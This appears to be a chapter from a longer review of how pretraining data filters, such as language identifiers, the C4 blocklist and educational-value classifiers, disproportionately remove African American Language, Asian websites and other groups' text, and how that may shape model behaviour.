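Subject matter, length and type of creator account for the low scores that the quality classifiers give Asian sites. Once these are controlled for, the penalty disappears, and Asian sites have a modest advantage under the Wikipedia classifier. A developer could keep many of those pages by setting a separate threshold for each topic. That would not work for the language identifiers or for perplexity, which again behaves like a language identifier.

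### Language identification as a hidden filter

The clearest regional gap in *AboutMe* comes from identifying English, a step that anyone building an English corpus has to take first and that few people think of as a judgement about quality. The language identifier CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe.

Topic explains only part of this gap. Manufacturing and equipment sites make up 29% of East Asian websites, and CLD2 removes 13% of pages on such sites but about 5% of all other pages. If topic were the only difference, East Asian sites would lose about 7% of their pages, or 1.5 times the usual rate.

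When the researchers looked at individual paragraphs, they found that the language identifiers labeled more of them as non-English in regions with low scores. Some of these were English sentences full of foreign names, products and places, so the label was wrong. Others really were in another language, because the page mixed languages or repeated its content in translation. The identifier correctly detects that such a page is only partly English, but the pipeline then discards the English part too. A filter that judged each paragraph separately would keep it.

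The 2.4 figure comes from an unusually strict cutoff. The simulation removed every page that CLD2 scored below 0.99, whereas The Pile used a threshold of 0.50. The lenient cutoff for fastText is more realistic, at 0.68 compared with the 0.65 used for RefinedWeb. The study may also understate the problem, because it began with pages that fastText had already scored above 0.5 and so left out any English pages that failed that check.

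*Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016) reports an earlier case of this kind of error. A popular language identifier labeled 13.2% of tweets in language associated with African Americans as non-English, compared with 7.6% of tweets in language associated with white Americans. The researchers read samples of the rejected tweets and found that most were in English.

The errors persist in recent pipelines. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a corpus covering many languages, reports that two terabytes of text were labeled as Dagbani, a language with about a million speakers and little presence online. Most of the text was English and German. The paper suggests that Wikipedia may be the cause, because developers often train language identifiers on it and its editions in small languages contain many untranslated articles copied from the English edition. Nobody has measured whose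 English is mislabeled this way.

### Similar exclusions in image filtering

Developers of image models also filter web data, usually with CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption matches its picture. In *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), Hong, Kohno and colleagues applied the standard CLIP filter to 12.8 million captioned images from DataComp, a public benchmark for filtering methods, and kept the top 30%. English captions passed 48% of the time, more often than captions in any other common language. Captions that mentioned gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people passed less often than those that mentioned other identities.

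The researchers also used face-recognition software to label a sample of 11,000 pictures. There were 42% more pictures of men than of women before filtering and 64% more afterward, although the pass rates for men and women differed by only 3.8 percentage points. Hong and colleagues use the term "exclusion amplification" for this pattern, in which groups with less data to begin with also lose more of it. Race was an exception. By the researchers' estimates, white people appeared in two-thirds of the pictures, but pictures of Black people passed most often. Captions that named prestigious occupations passed slightly less often, the opposite of the link in *AboutMe*, although these captions describe the person pictured and not the author.

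As with the Asian websites, language explains part of the regional gap. Among English captions, the gap between Western and non-Western sources was smaller but did not disappear. Some groups' pictures may come from websites with better captions, so Hong and colleagues do not claim that CLIP reacts to the groups themselves.

They trained no models, but a Google DeepMind team later did. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared a model trained on 5 billion English image-caption pairs chosen by CLIP with one trained on an unfiltered English sample of the same size. The filtered data gave better results on standard, Western-centered tests, such as naming the object in a photograph, but worse results on tests of cultural diversity, which use household items and landmarks from around the world. Both training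 sets were in English, so excluding other languages did not cause the loss.

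## African American Language in filtered corpora

The school newspapers and *AboutMe* websites came with no measure of dialect, but other researchers have searched training corpora directly for African American Language (AAL), a rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans speak. Its grammar allows "he running", for example, where Mainstream English, the variety of classrooms and newspapers, requires "he is running".

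### What the C4 blocklist removed

The list of obscenities that C4 uses as a blocklist originally kept such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version built without the list and found that the list had removed 30 million of 395 million documents. These made up 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, presumably because a longer page is more likely to contain a listed word.

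Much of the lost text was not obscene. The researchers sorted 100,000 removed documents into 50 groups by vocabulary, and the largely sexual groups held only 31% of them. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. The list was more likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. In a sample of the removed pages, the researchers judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual, including some about same-sex marriage.

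Dodge and colleagues measured dialect with a program that estimates which variety of English a text belongs to. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents the program labeled African American and 32% of those it labeled Hispanic-aligned, but only 6.2% of those it labeled white-aligned. One listed word is a reclaimed slur that people find less offensive from a Black speaker than from a white one, and a word list can't take the speaker into account. Dodge and colleagues recommend that developers stop using blocklists on web text.

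The blocklist is not the main reason C4 has so little AAL. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) later used the same program and counted 447,032 AAL documents without the blocklist and 280,604 with it, a loss of 37%. Even the larger number is only 0.11% of the corpus. Both versions had already been through C4's other rules, including a strict test for English and the deletion of lines without final punctuation. Neither paper measured how much AAL the crawl contained before those rules were applied.

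### AAL in twelve corpora

Deas and colleagues applied the program to 12 open corpora and counted the documents for which AAL was the most likely label. The table shows some of these corpora, including both versions of C4.

| Corpus | Main filtering of its web text | Documents labeled AAL |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | Very little | 0.18% |
| Dolma | Hand-written rules | 0.12% |
| RefinedWeb | Hand-written rules | 0.12% |
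| C4 without blocklist | Hand-written rules | 0.11% |
| C4 | Hand-written rules and blocklist | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | Hand-written rules | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | Rules and a quality classifier | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu | Rules and an educational-value classifier | 0.0009% |

The RedPajama-v2 figure is rough. It comes from a sample, with a margin of error of 0.09 percentage points, and the paper's own counts (684,099 labeled documents out of 176 million) give 0.39%.

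African American Language (AAL) is rarest in the most strictly filtered corpora, but the corpora also differ in which crawls they use and how their developers removed duplicates. RefinedWeb and FineWeb both use rule-based filtering, yet their shares of AAL differ by a factor of four.

FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu make a cleaner comparison, because FineWeb-Edu is the subset of FineWeb that a classifier rated as useful for teaching. By the paper's document counts, the classifier kept about 1 in 27 documents overall and about 1 in 900 of those labeled AAL. If both groups' scores were normally distributed with equal spread, these rates would put their averages about 1.3 standard deviations apart. Dialect may not account for all of that gap. Deas and colleagues could match only 5% of C4's AAL documents to a known type of website, but most of those came from entertainment sites, which would probably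 get low educational scores in any dialect.

### What the dialect program finds

All these percentages depend on one program. *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* introduced it and fitted it to 60 million tweets with known locations, using census data on race and ethnicity. The program therefore learned which words are typical of tweets from areas where many Black people live. It may not work well on web pages, which are usually longer than tweets and cover different subjects.

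Deas and colleagues checked the program that estimates the probability that a text contains African American Language (AAL) by asking three native AAL speakers with training in linguistics or language technology to read 1,054 texts from C4. The speakers found AAL features in 45% of the texts the program scored between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those it scored above 0.9. Many of the texts wrongly identified as AAL were lists of search terms and names of rap artists, which resemble AAL in vocabulary but are not anyone's speech.

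Weighting these results by the number of documents at each level gives a confirmation rate of about 42%. This rate covers only documents with a probability above 0.5, which make up at most about a fifth of those labeled AAL in C4. The annotators read none of the rest, which got the label because AAL was slightly more probable than three other categories.

The program can also make the opposite mistake and miss AAL on a page that is mostly in Mainstream English. Nobody knows how often this happens, so the true share could be higher or lower than the share in the table. These errors also affect comparisons between corpora. For example, a filter that deleted every list of rappers' names would lower a corpus's AAL count without removing any AAL.

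Deas and colleagues call AAL underrepresented relative to the US population. That is a demanding standard, since people who speak AAL often write in Mainstream English.

### Sixteen filters and the Wikipedia exceptions

Deas and colleagues also tested 16 filters directly, including language identifiers, a toxicity classifier, several kinds of quality classifiers, and large models prompted to rate a page. They took 235,490 pages from RedPajama-v2 that the program scored as at least 80% likely to be AAL, and an equal number that it scored as at least 80% likely to be white-aligned English.

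The filters use different scales, so the researchers converted each score $x$ into

$$z=\frac{x-\bar{x}}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is that filter's average and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. A page with a $z$ of 1 scores one standard deviation above average. For perplexity, where a low value is good, they reversed the sign. They then compared the average $z$ of the two groups. Thirteen of the 16 filters favored the Mainstream English pages.

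Two of the three exceptions are classifiers that used only Wikipedia as their example of good text. This is surprising, since Wikipedia is written almost entirely in Mainstream English. Subject matter may explain it. Wikipedia has many articles about musicians and albums, and in *AboutMe* the Wikipedia classifier scored musicians' pages highly. If many of the supposed AAL pages are about rap artists, a Wikipedia classifier could score them highly because of their topic. Classifiers that mixed Wikipedia with books and pages linked from Reddit still favored Mainstream English.

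The 80% threshold is a serious weakness in this test. In C4, native speakers confirmed AAL in only about 30% of the texts above it. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the "AAL" pages contain no AAL, and many are keyword lists that a good filter should reject. The "AAL" pages also averaged 510 units of text, against 785 for the mainstream pages. Deas and colleagues report average scores, not retention rates.

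A second test used collections known to contain AAL or language like it: transcribed conversations, tweets and hip hop lyrics. Eleven filters scored the conversations highest, and 12 scored tweets above lyrics, so register matters a good deal within AAL. The test had no mainstream conversations or lyrics for comparison, so it can't show whether a filter also penalizes the dialect. Deas and colleagues suspect that sources matter more than filters here, because few transcripts of natural conversation are online.

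Matched pairs would solve several of these problems. In one existing dataset, people rewrote 2,019 AAL tweets in Mainstream English, so topic and meaning stay nearly fixed and no program has to guess the dialect. Deas and colleagues did not run their filters on such pairs. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) measured the perplexity of the tweets and their rewrites with a range of language models. On average across the models, the AAL tweet had higher perplexity than its rewrite in 92% of pairs, and its perplexity was typically 2.9 times as high.

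*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports a similar gap on a larger set of tweets. Across six models, the perplexity of AAL continuations was 2.4 to 5.1 times that of mainstream ones. That may be an overestimate, because a language model wrote the mainstream versions, and such text is probably easier for other models to predict. Yang's pairs avoid this problem. AAL therefore still has higher perplexity when topic and meaning are held constant. The small models that CCNet used as filters were not tested, but they were trained only on Wikipedia and so probably saw even less AAL. It is still an open question whether quality classifiers also penalize AAL when topic and meaning are held constant.

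### Why more AAL text is not always better

A developer who turned off the filters would recover some genuine AAL along with a lot of poor substitutes. Native speakers thought 51% of the C4 texts in which they found AAL features were unlikely to have been written by an AAL speaker. Most of those didn't seem to have been written by a human. Others were forum posts and corporate social media posts imitating AAL, such as an advertisement that urged readers to "ball out" by clicking a link.

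Lyrics are another large component of the AAL in C4. About 12% of C4's AAL documents, and nearly 15% in the version without the blocklist, share a run of at least eight tokens with a hip hop song. Deas and colleagues consider this an underestimate because their lyrics collection is incomplete and spellings vary, although common phrases could also match by chance. Lyrics are part of Black culture, but few people talk to an assistant in lyrics, and the training data doesn't mark which texts are songs.

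The annotators also judged whether a language model should ever produce each text. In C4, they considered 29% of the AAL texts inappropriate and 24% likely to reinforce stereotypes. Both rates were higher in the version without the blocklist, so the list did remove some text that AAL speakers found harmful. These judgments are very personal. The annotators agreed only slightly on appropriateness and no more than chance on stereotypes, so three other annotators might have given quite different percentages.

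The blocklist removed AAL unevenly. Deas and colleagues used a second program to detect 17 grammatical features and found that the blocklist made all of them rarer. Sentences like "he running" were the most common type before filtering but not afterward. Because such features vary by region and class, the loss may affect some AAL speakers more than others.

The data a developer should add also depends on the model's purpose. Deas and colleagues cite research in which African American users preferred chatbots that reply in Mainstream English. A model may need training on AAL to understand its users even if it doesn't need to imitate them, but ordinary pretraining teaches it to predict whatever text it is trained on.

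### How current models handle the same content in two dialects

Yang looked for the effects of dialect in finished models, and first checked that the matched texts mean the same thing. An embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, gave the paired tweets a similarity of 0.92 out of 1, compared with an average of 0.41 for unrelated texts. The paired tweets share many words, which may have raised their score, but the versions are still unlikely to differ greatly in meaning.

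Yang then gave eight models up to 1,200 problems in mathematics, logic, programming and planning, each in Mainstream English and in a version that AAL speakers had rewritten. Every model did worse on the AAL versions, with or without step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning, the gaps ranged from 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, since succeeded by GPT-6, fell from 91.1% to 88.0%, which means about a third more wrong answers.

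The way a finished model's tokenizer splits words doesn't explain much of the accuracy gap. Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens before a model reads it, tend to break AAL spellings into more pieces. But when Yang made nine models read the problems one character at a time, the gap widened for five of them and narrowed for four. The remaining explanation is what the model learned in training.

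Yang's most unusual test looked at how a model would learn from each text. In training, the model's error on a text $x$, written $\ell(x;\theta)$, determines a gradient

$$g(x)=\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x;\theta),$$

a list of the directions in which to adjust the model's numbers $\theta$ to predict that text better. Two texts with similar gradients push the model in similar directions. One might expect a math problem to have much the same gradient in either dialect. In nine base models, however, the gradients of matched pairs had an average similarity of 0.35, while those of two unrelated mainstream problems had an average of 0.57. Relative to the spread among unrelated problems, matched pairs were 2.6 standard deviations less alike. Deleting 15% of the characters from a mainstream problem had about the same effect.

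Yang's experiment doesn't quite support the conclusion that AAL content is harder for models to learn from. A gradient reflects everything the model has to predict, including spelling and grammar, and two mainstream problems from the same benchmark share a lot of both. A model can also learn more from a surprising text than from a familiar one. These models had already finished pretraining, probably on very little AAL, so its unfamiliarity may be a result of earlier data choices. Using that unfamiliarity as a reason to filter out AAL again would be circular.

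### Dialect in reward models

Post-training could correct such differences or add new ones. Developers often use a reward model, which scores an assistant's possible answers in place of human raters. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They used rules to translate all the text into AAL and checked whether the models still scored the better answer higher. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. When a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model correctly scored a refusal above an answer that gave the PIN, but it reversed that ranking when the same exchange was in AAL.

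The evidence that reward models penalize AAL itself is less consistent. All 17 models scored the mainstream answers higher than rule-based AAL translations of them. But on 2,365 pairs with human-written AAL, nine models scored the AAL version significantly higher, and only six scored the mainstream version significantly higher. The rules may produce text that looks more like bad mainstream writing than like AAL. In an earlier paper, AAL speakers rated the output of one of the translation tools only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. The test on human-written AAL is also flawed, because Mire and colleagues had to score those texts without any prompt.

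Yang found similar inconsistency in ten newer reward models, which scored the same correct answer after a question in each dialect. Average scores were higher after mainstream questions in programming, but after AAL questions in logic and planning. Two reward models from the same developer had opposite preferences, depending on whether the developer started from a base model or one already trained to follow instructions. Single tokens found only in dialect texts generally scored higher than those found only in mainstream texts.

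Some of these differences may have no effect on training. If a reward model adds two points to every answer when the question is in AAL, methods that compare several answers to the same question are unaffected. The loss of accuracy in Mire and colleagues' test is more worrying, because it means the reward model more often scores the wrong answer higher.

### Prejudice that appears only through dialect

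Getting fewer problems right in AAL is a failure of capability. A model can also judge the speaker, which concerns values in the sense of learned behavior. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) showed 12 models texts such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" alongside mainstream versions and asked what the writer was like, without ever mentioning race.

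Three older models, GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, all associated AAL most strongly with the same five adjectives: dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant and lazy. The models also assigned AAL speakers less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials, they were more likely to convict AAL speakers and to choose the death penalty for them. The researchers tested whether a general bias against dialects or against nonstandard spelling explained the results, and found that neither did.

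Human feedback changed models' overt statements about African Americans without removing the prejudice against African American Language (AAL). When prompted directly about African Americans, GPT-4 produced adjectives such as "intelligent" and "brilliant", but its top associations with AAL included "suspicious" and "aggressive".

Google trained T5 on C4 after the blocklist had removed much of the AAL, while OpenAI trained GPT-2 on pages linked from Reddit. GPT-2 learned the same stereotypes as T5, which suggests that the blocklist didn't cause the prejudice. Filtering in general may still have contributed, since both corpora probably contained little AAL.

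There is some evidence that a model's dialect preference can change with little effect on its general capability. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, most of the six models continued an AAL text in Mainstream English more often than in AAL when offered both options. The researchers then adjusted the models' internal signals along the direction that separates AAL from mainstream text. The models chose the AAL continuation 18 to 24 percentage points more often, while their accuracy on tests of general knowledge and mathematics changed by at most 2.5 points. Because this method involves no training data, it shows only that dialect preference and capability are separable in a finished model.

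### An experiment that would isolate the filter

None of these studies shows that quality filtering caused the gaps in models. The studies of filters trained no language models, and the studies of models used finished ones that differ in data, training and post-training. Yang says the research cannot identify when the disparities arise because it did not train any models. AAL might be rare in training data mainly because it is rare on the web, and the stereotypes might come from what people write about AAL speakers in Mainstream English.

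A controlled experiment could separate these causes:

1. Start with one crawl before quality filtering. Have AAL speakers label a large sample of web pages, noting register and apparent imitation, and use the labels to build a better detector.
2. Apply a standard quality filter to make the first training set.
3. Make a second set by restoring the AAL documents that the filter rejected. Remove an equal amount of other text so that both sets are the same size.
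4. Make a third set by restoring rejected Mainstream English documents instead, matched to the AAL ones in topic, format, length and quality score.
5. Train identical models on each set, several times over, and give them all the same post-training.
6. Before and after post-training, test them on matched problems in both dialects, on Hofmann and colleagues' questions about speakers, and on ordinary benchmarks.

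The third set is needed because restoring low-scoring text of any kind might change a model. If restoring the AAL documents narrowed the dialect gaps and restoring other low-scoring text did not, the filter would be at least partly responsible for those gaps. If benchmark scores also held steady, a developer could undo that part of the filter's effect without losing capability.

The restored text might contain too little AAL to make a visible difference, since 0.1% of a 100-billion-token training set is only about 100 million tokens. Another training set with ten or a hundred times as much AAL from new sources, such as conversations recorded with the speakers' consent, would help interpret a null result. If that set narrowed the gaps and the restored documents did not, the shortage of AAL on the web would matter more than the filter.

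## Educational-value scores and the preference for encyclopedic style

FineWeb-Edu has the smallest share of African American Language of the corpora Deas and colleagues measured. Its filter selects pages that would be useful in a school, an aim unrelated to dialect. But pages tend to score higher on this kind of filter when someone rewrites them to read like Wikipedia articles, even if the facts stay the same. Either the filter gives higher scores to the encyclopedic style itself, or the rewriting makes the text better.

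### How FineWeb-Edu is made

The developers began with FineWeb, 15 trillion tokens of English web text that had passed only hand-written rules and deduplication. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes what they did next:

1. They had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a large model from Meta, rate 460,000 random pages from 0 to 5.
2. They trained a small classifier to copy 410,000 of these ratings and kept the other 50,000 to check it. It is a linear regression on the output of an existing embedding model.
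3. They scored all of FineWeb, rounded each score to a whole number and kept the pages that got at least a 3.

That left 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of FineWeb.

The prompt tells Llama to rate each page by adding up to five points. A page gets one point for basic information on an educational topic and another for touching on something relevant to education, even in a superficial or incoherent way. It gets a third if it is coherent and introduces key concepts from a school curriculum. The fourth is for pages that resemble a textbook chapter and have "a clear and consistent writing style", and the fifth is for outstanding pages that are easy to follow. The developers aimed the prompt at younger pupils so that Llama wouldn't favor very technical pages, such as abstracts of research papers.

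The FineWeb-Edu scoring prompt covers coherence as well as content. Pages need a score of at least 3 to be kept, and coherence is part of what separates a 3 from a 2. The classifier has an F1 of 82% on the held-back pages, but this measures how well it reproduces Llama's judgments, and a teacher might disagree with both Llama and the classifier.

The developers chose a minimum score of 3 as the best compromise between tests of knowledge and reasoning and other tests. In models with 1.71 billion parameters, FineWeb-Edu raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Both are exams, so it isn't surprising that school-like text helps. When Wettig and colleagues applied the same filter in *Organize the Web*, accuracy rose from 62.2% to 71.9% on the easier ARC questions but fell from 57.5% to 56.0% on HellaSwag and from 71.3% to 69.9% on PIQA,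 which tests common sense about physical objects.

### DCLM's classifier

DCLM defined quality with a fastText classifier rather than in words. The classifier was trained on about 400,000 documents, half of them random web text and half the instructions and Reddit explanations mentioned earlier. GPT-4 wrote most of the answers to the instructions.

*DataComp-LM* also tested filters based on more traditional reference corpora, with the same top-10% cutoff and models of 7 billion parameters. Scores are averages over 22 tasks, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. Models scored 41.0 when the filter's reference text was the instructions and Reddit explanations, 37.5 when it was an approximation of GPT-3's mix, and 35.7 when it was Wikipedia alone. At least on these tasks, resemblance to Wikipedia is a fairly poor guide to which pages help a model, so a filter for capability doesn't have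 to favor encyclopedic text. DCLM's filter still favors a particular style, that of a helpful answer.

### Rewriting 100,000 pages

Mateusz Klimaszewski and Piotr Andruszkiewicz tested educational-value classifiers more directly in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* They took 100,000 random pages from FineWeb and had the language model Qwen 2.5 72B rewrite each one in the style of Wikipedia. They instructed it to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing new, and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two classifiers from Nvidia. The last column below shows how many pages scored 2 or less before rewriting but passed a threshold of 3 afterward.

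| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Newly admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral (Nvidia) | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron (Nvidia) | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

These percentages come from the body of the paper. The abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu, but the body gives that figure for Nvidia's Mixtral classifier.

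A rise of 0.30 points can substantially enlarge the corpus because few pages normally pass FineWeb-Edu's threshold. If the filter normally keeps about 9% of the text, raising that share to about 15% would enlarge the corpus by roughly two-thirds.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also used FineWeb-Edu's classifier to score 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject domains, and the average score rose after rewriting in every domain. Because the experiment compares each page with its rewritten version, differences in subject can't explain the result, which is a big advantage over the studies of school newspapers and personal websites. However, the agreement between the three classifiers is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three use the same embedding model.

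Their main concern is security. Someone who wanted to promote an agenda could write web pages in an encyclopedic style to get them past the filter.

### Better style or better text?

The rewriting changed more than register, despite the prompt. Web pages contain menus, credits and half-finished sentences, and a model asked for a Wikipedia article will tidy these up. *RePro* (2025) describes a system that rewrites web pages for pretraining while trying to keep their style, structure and genre. The system removes navigation text and image placeholders and clarifies the logic where it has gaps, and the rewritten pages rank higher on a fastText quality classifier. FineWeb-Edu uses a different kind of classifier, but the result suggests that a page can score higher without becoming more encyclopedic.

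Two of the published examples are hard to explain this way. One is a short, chatty review of a chocolate and rose tea, with almost no clutter to remove. The rewrite changes "I" to "a user" and adds a heading, and the score rises from 0.52 to 2.76. FineWeb-Edu's developers would round that up to 3 and keep the page. The other is a blogger's invitation to reply to a haiku, and its score rises from −0.04 to 1.79. Neither page teaches anything from a school curriculum, before or after rewriting. A lesson on binary code scored 4.17 before rewriting and 4.15 after, although the rewriting model, contrary to its instructions, added a closing sentence recommending the lesson to educators.

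I think these examples make it likely that the classifier rewards register itself. They don't show how much of the average gain comes from register, because the researchers chose them as illustrations. If tidying and added material also contribute to the gain, 0.30 is too high an estimate of register's average effect.

A better test would score three versions of each page: the original, a tidied version in the author's own voice, and an encyclopedic version. The difference in score between the last two would mostly reflect register. *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) describes similar material for Portuguese, in which a model rewrote the same web documents in four styles, including an encyclopedic one and one with short sentences and common words. Because every version was rewritten by a model, comparing their scores would help separate the effect of style from the effect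 of rewriting.

That project rewrote low-scoring documents as well as high-scoring ones, which gives developers an alternative to discarding text. Rewriting a low-scoring page in an encyclopedic style could keep its facts but would lose the author's voice and any dialect.

### The human ratings

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also tested whether the fault lies with the small classifiers or with the large model whose ratings they copy. They had master's students, three per document, rate 100 documents using FineWeb-Edu's prompt. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B, and the researchers conclude that much of the problem starts with the large model's ratings.

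The 0.77 figure doesn't apply to web pages in general. The researchers picked documents whose classifier scores changed most after rewriting, so the scores on these documents were unusually unstable. They then balanced the sample so that every score from Llama was equally common, whereas the average web page scores only a little above 1. A page with the top score of 5 can be overrated but not underrated, so a sample with many high scores will tend to contain many overestimates, even if Llama errs in both directions equally often on ordinary pages.

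A gap of 0.77 would also be fairly harmless if it were the same for every page, because developers could raise the threshold. It would be a problem if Llama's scores exceeded people's by more on encyclopedic pages than on others. Testing this would require both the students and Llama to rate the original and rewritten versions of each page.

Even then, agreement with people wouldn't show that a score is useful for training. For *DataComp-LM*, 16 AI graduate students and professors judged 499 documents. The filter that agreed with them best ranked a good document above a bad one about 82% of the time, but the model trained on the data it selected averaged only about 28.5 across 22 tasks. Several fastText filters led to averages above 31, and the fastText filters that produced the best and worst models agreed with the judges about equally well, at around 73%. *DataComp-LM* suggests that people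 may choose documents that are too similar to each other.

### How the filter changes a model's fit to different texts

The studies of African American Language did not compare two models that differ only in the filter. FineWeb's developers trained such a pair, one on FineWeb and one on FineWeb-Edu, and measured each model's perplexity on many kinds of text (lower is better).

| Text | FineWeb model | FineWeb-Edu model |
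|---|---|---|
| Research papers from arXiv | 32.3 | 23.4 |
| Wikipedia, biology | 12.7 | 10.2 |
| Wikipedia, history by region | 13.6 | 11.6 |
| Wikipedia, sports and recreation | 11.3 | 14.7 |
| Wikipedia, arts and entertainment | 13.7 | 19.0 |
| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Tweets, white-aligned | 98.5 | 192.4 |
| Tweets, African American-aligned | 246.9 | 575.1 |

The FineWeb-Edu model predicts Wikipedia articles on biology and history better and those on sports and entertainment worse, though the articles have much the same style. This suggests that the filter doesn't select mainly for encyclopedic register, which should have improved prediction on all subjects. Some of these articles may have been in the training data, because the developers deliberately left overlaps in place. If that explains the difference, the filter must have kept the science articles and dropped the entertainment ones,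 which also points to subject matter. Register can change an individual page's score, as the rewriting experiment shows, but subject has more influence on what ends up in the corpus. This fits the finding in *Organize the Web* that the mix of topics and formats accounts for most of the benefit of FineWeb-Edu's filter.

The tweet results are the most direct evidence so far that a quality filter affects how a model handles a dialect. Filtering doubled the perplexity of white-aligned tweets and multiplied that of African American-aligned tweets by 2.3. Most of the loss is therefore common to both groups and probably comes from the shortage of informal text, but the loss is larger for African American Language. The comparison uses small base models. Perplexity also measures only prediction, and a model that predicts a dialect badly may still answer questions in it reasonably well.

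### Four kinds of quality

FineWeb-Edu's prompt combines subject, coherence and style in one number. Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *QuRating*, separated four qualities: a polished and beautiful writing style, the amount of facts and trivia, educational value, and the expertise a reader needs. For each quality, GPT-3.5 compared 250,000 pairs of texts and said which had more of it. A smaller model then learned a rating $s$ for each text such that

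$$P(B\text{ preferred to }A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_B-s_A)}}.$$

A text rated one point above another wins the comparison 73% of the time.

The researchers used the ratings to select 30 billion tokens from a corpus of 260 billion. Their best method, which had no fixed cutoff, drew documents at random with probability proportional to $e^{s/2}$, where $s$ is the rating rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. A document one standard deviation above average was therefore about 1.6 times as likely to be drawn as an average one. They trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on each selection and compared it with a baseline model trained on a uniform random sample. The baseline averaged 44.9% on ten tasks.

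They also applied the ratings to the *AboutMe* websites, keeping 10% of pages. The table shows two of the most favored and two of the least favored roles under each criterion.

| Criterion | Change in accuracy, in points | Kept most often | Kept least often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style | +0.1 | art therapists 17%, celebrants 16% | hackers 8%, YouTubers 8% |
| Facts and trivia | +1.3 | postdoctoral fellows 19%, geologists 17% | manicurists 6%, seamstresses 7% |
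| Educational value | +1.8 | pathologists 18%, classroom teachers 17% | bands 6%, DJs 7% |
| Required expertise | +1.1 | postdoctoral fellows 22%, research scientists 18% | crafters 6%, quilters 6% |

Selecting for educational value worked about as well as training on 50% more random text. Selecting for writing style barely improved performance on these tasks, but it still changed whose pages were included, keeping 12% of pages from Southern and Western Europe and 8% from Eastern and Southern Asia. A developer could drop the style criterion, and the regional skew it introduces, with hardly any loss of capability.

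Quality and values are harder to separate for the other three criteria. Selecting for facts or expertise removed more pages by people in conventionally female roles, including those who described themselves as "mommy" or "mummy". These comparisons don't control for subject, which may explain some of the difference, since quilters, for example, presumably write about quilts. When the researchers kept only the top 10% of pages instead of sampling, the gaps between groups became much larger.

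These results don't settle whether encyclopedic style is useful, because GPT-3.5 did not judge its usefulness. According to *QuRating*, the word "beautiful" favored literary writing and the word "polished" favored academic writing.

Some documents with high educational ratings were about schools and universities but taught nothing. FineWeb-Edu may have the same flaw, since its filter increased the share of pages on "Education, Learning, Teaching" more than that of most other topics. What counts as educational also varies between implementations of the same scale. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea, 2025) applied FineWeb-Edu's five-point scale to Romanian text, with ratings from Google's Gemma 3. Pages on food and dining were about equally common in the unfiltered English and Romanian corpora, but the Romanian filter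 increased their share and the English one reduced it. The two filters differ in language and in the model that supplied the ratings, so either could explain the result.

### Training on one register at a time

If encyclopedic text were simply better for training, models trained on it should outperform models trained on other registers. Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Register Always Matters*. They used a classifier to sort web pages by register, then trained a separate 1.71-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens from each register, repeating text where a register had too little. They averaged each model's accuracy over nine benchmarks.

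| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered mix of registers | 45.7% |
| Descriptions of things and people | 45.2% |
| Opinion (reviews, opinion blogs, sermons) | 44.7% |
| How-to instructions | 44.7% |
| All informational text, including wikis | 43.7% |
| Discussion forums | 43.1% |
| News | 41.8% |
| Advertising and commercial pages | 39.3% |
| Song lyrics and poems | 35.8% |

No single register beat the unfiltered mix. Informational text did best on MMLU and ARC, where FineWeb-Edu's gains are largest, but its results elsewhere were mediocre to poor. Opinion text did well on questions about everyday common sense and social situations. News did badly, although GPT-3's filter scored it highly.

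Combinations of registers did better. A mix of instructions and descriptions reached 46.6%, the same as a model trained on FineWeb, and adding opinion raised it to 47.5%. The researchers trained only one model on each dataset, so differences of a point or less could be chance. The benchmarks also disadvantage some registers. Myntti and colleagues point out that none of them tests poetry, so the result for lyrics doesn't mean lyrics are worthless.

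They also did not hold topic fixed, so opinion pages may help because of what people review rather than how they write. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig and colleagues found that the topic and format of web pages are nearly independent, with a normalized mutual information of about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer could therefore probably vary the format of the training data while keeping its topics almost the same.

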